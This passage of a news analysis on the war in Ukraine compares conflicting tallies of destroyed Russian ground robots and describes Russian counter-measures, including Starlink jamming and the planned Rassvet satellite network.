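The count for 2026 alone is higher than the General Staff's total since 2022, so the two must measure different things. A robot hit by a drone may survive, and several crews may report hitting the same one. The General Staff's figures imply about nine robots destroyed a day between May and November, while the ministry reported more than 500 destroyed or knocked out in August, or about 16 a day. Both sets of figures show that Russia now uses ground robots in large numbers. Ukraine also says, though it has an interest in saying so, that these losses are forcing Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs.

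Russia hunts Ukraine's robots with drones, mines their routes and attacks their communication links. Since mid-2026 it has used jammers such as the Volna Kupol Garant to flood the frequencies of Ukrainian Starlink terminals, Bidochko writes. The jammers are mainly used against drones flying far behind the front, but they can also disrupt ground robots that use Starlink. Russia is also building its own satellite network, Rassvet. Bidochko expects Russian forces to be able to control aerial drones anywhere in Ukraine once the network is fully operational. Rassvet might also restore the long-range link that Russia's ground robots lost when SpaceX cut them off in February.
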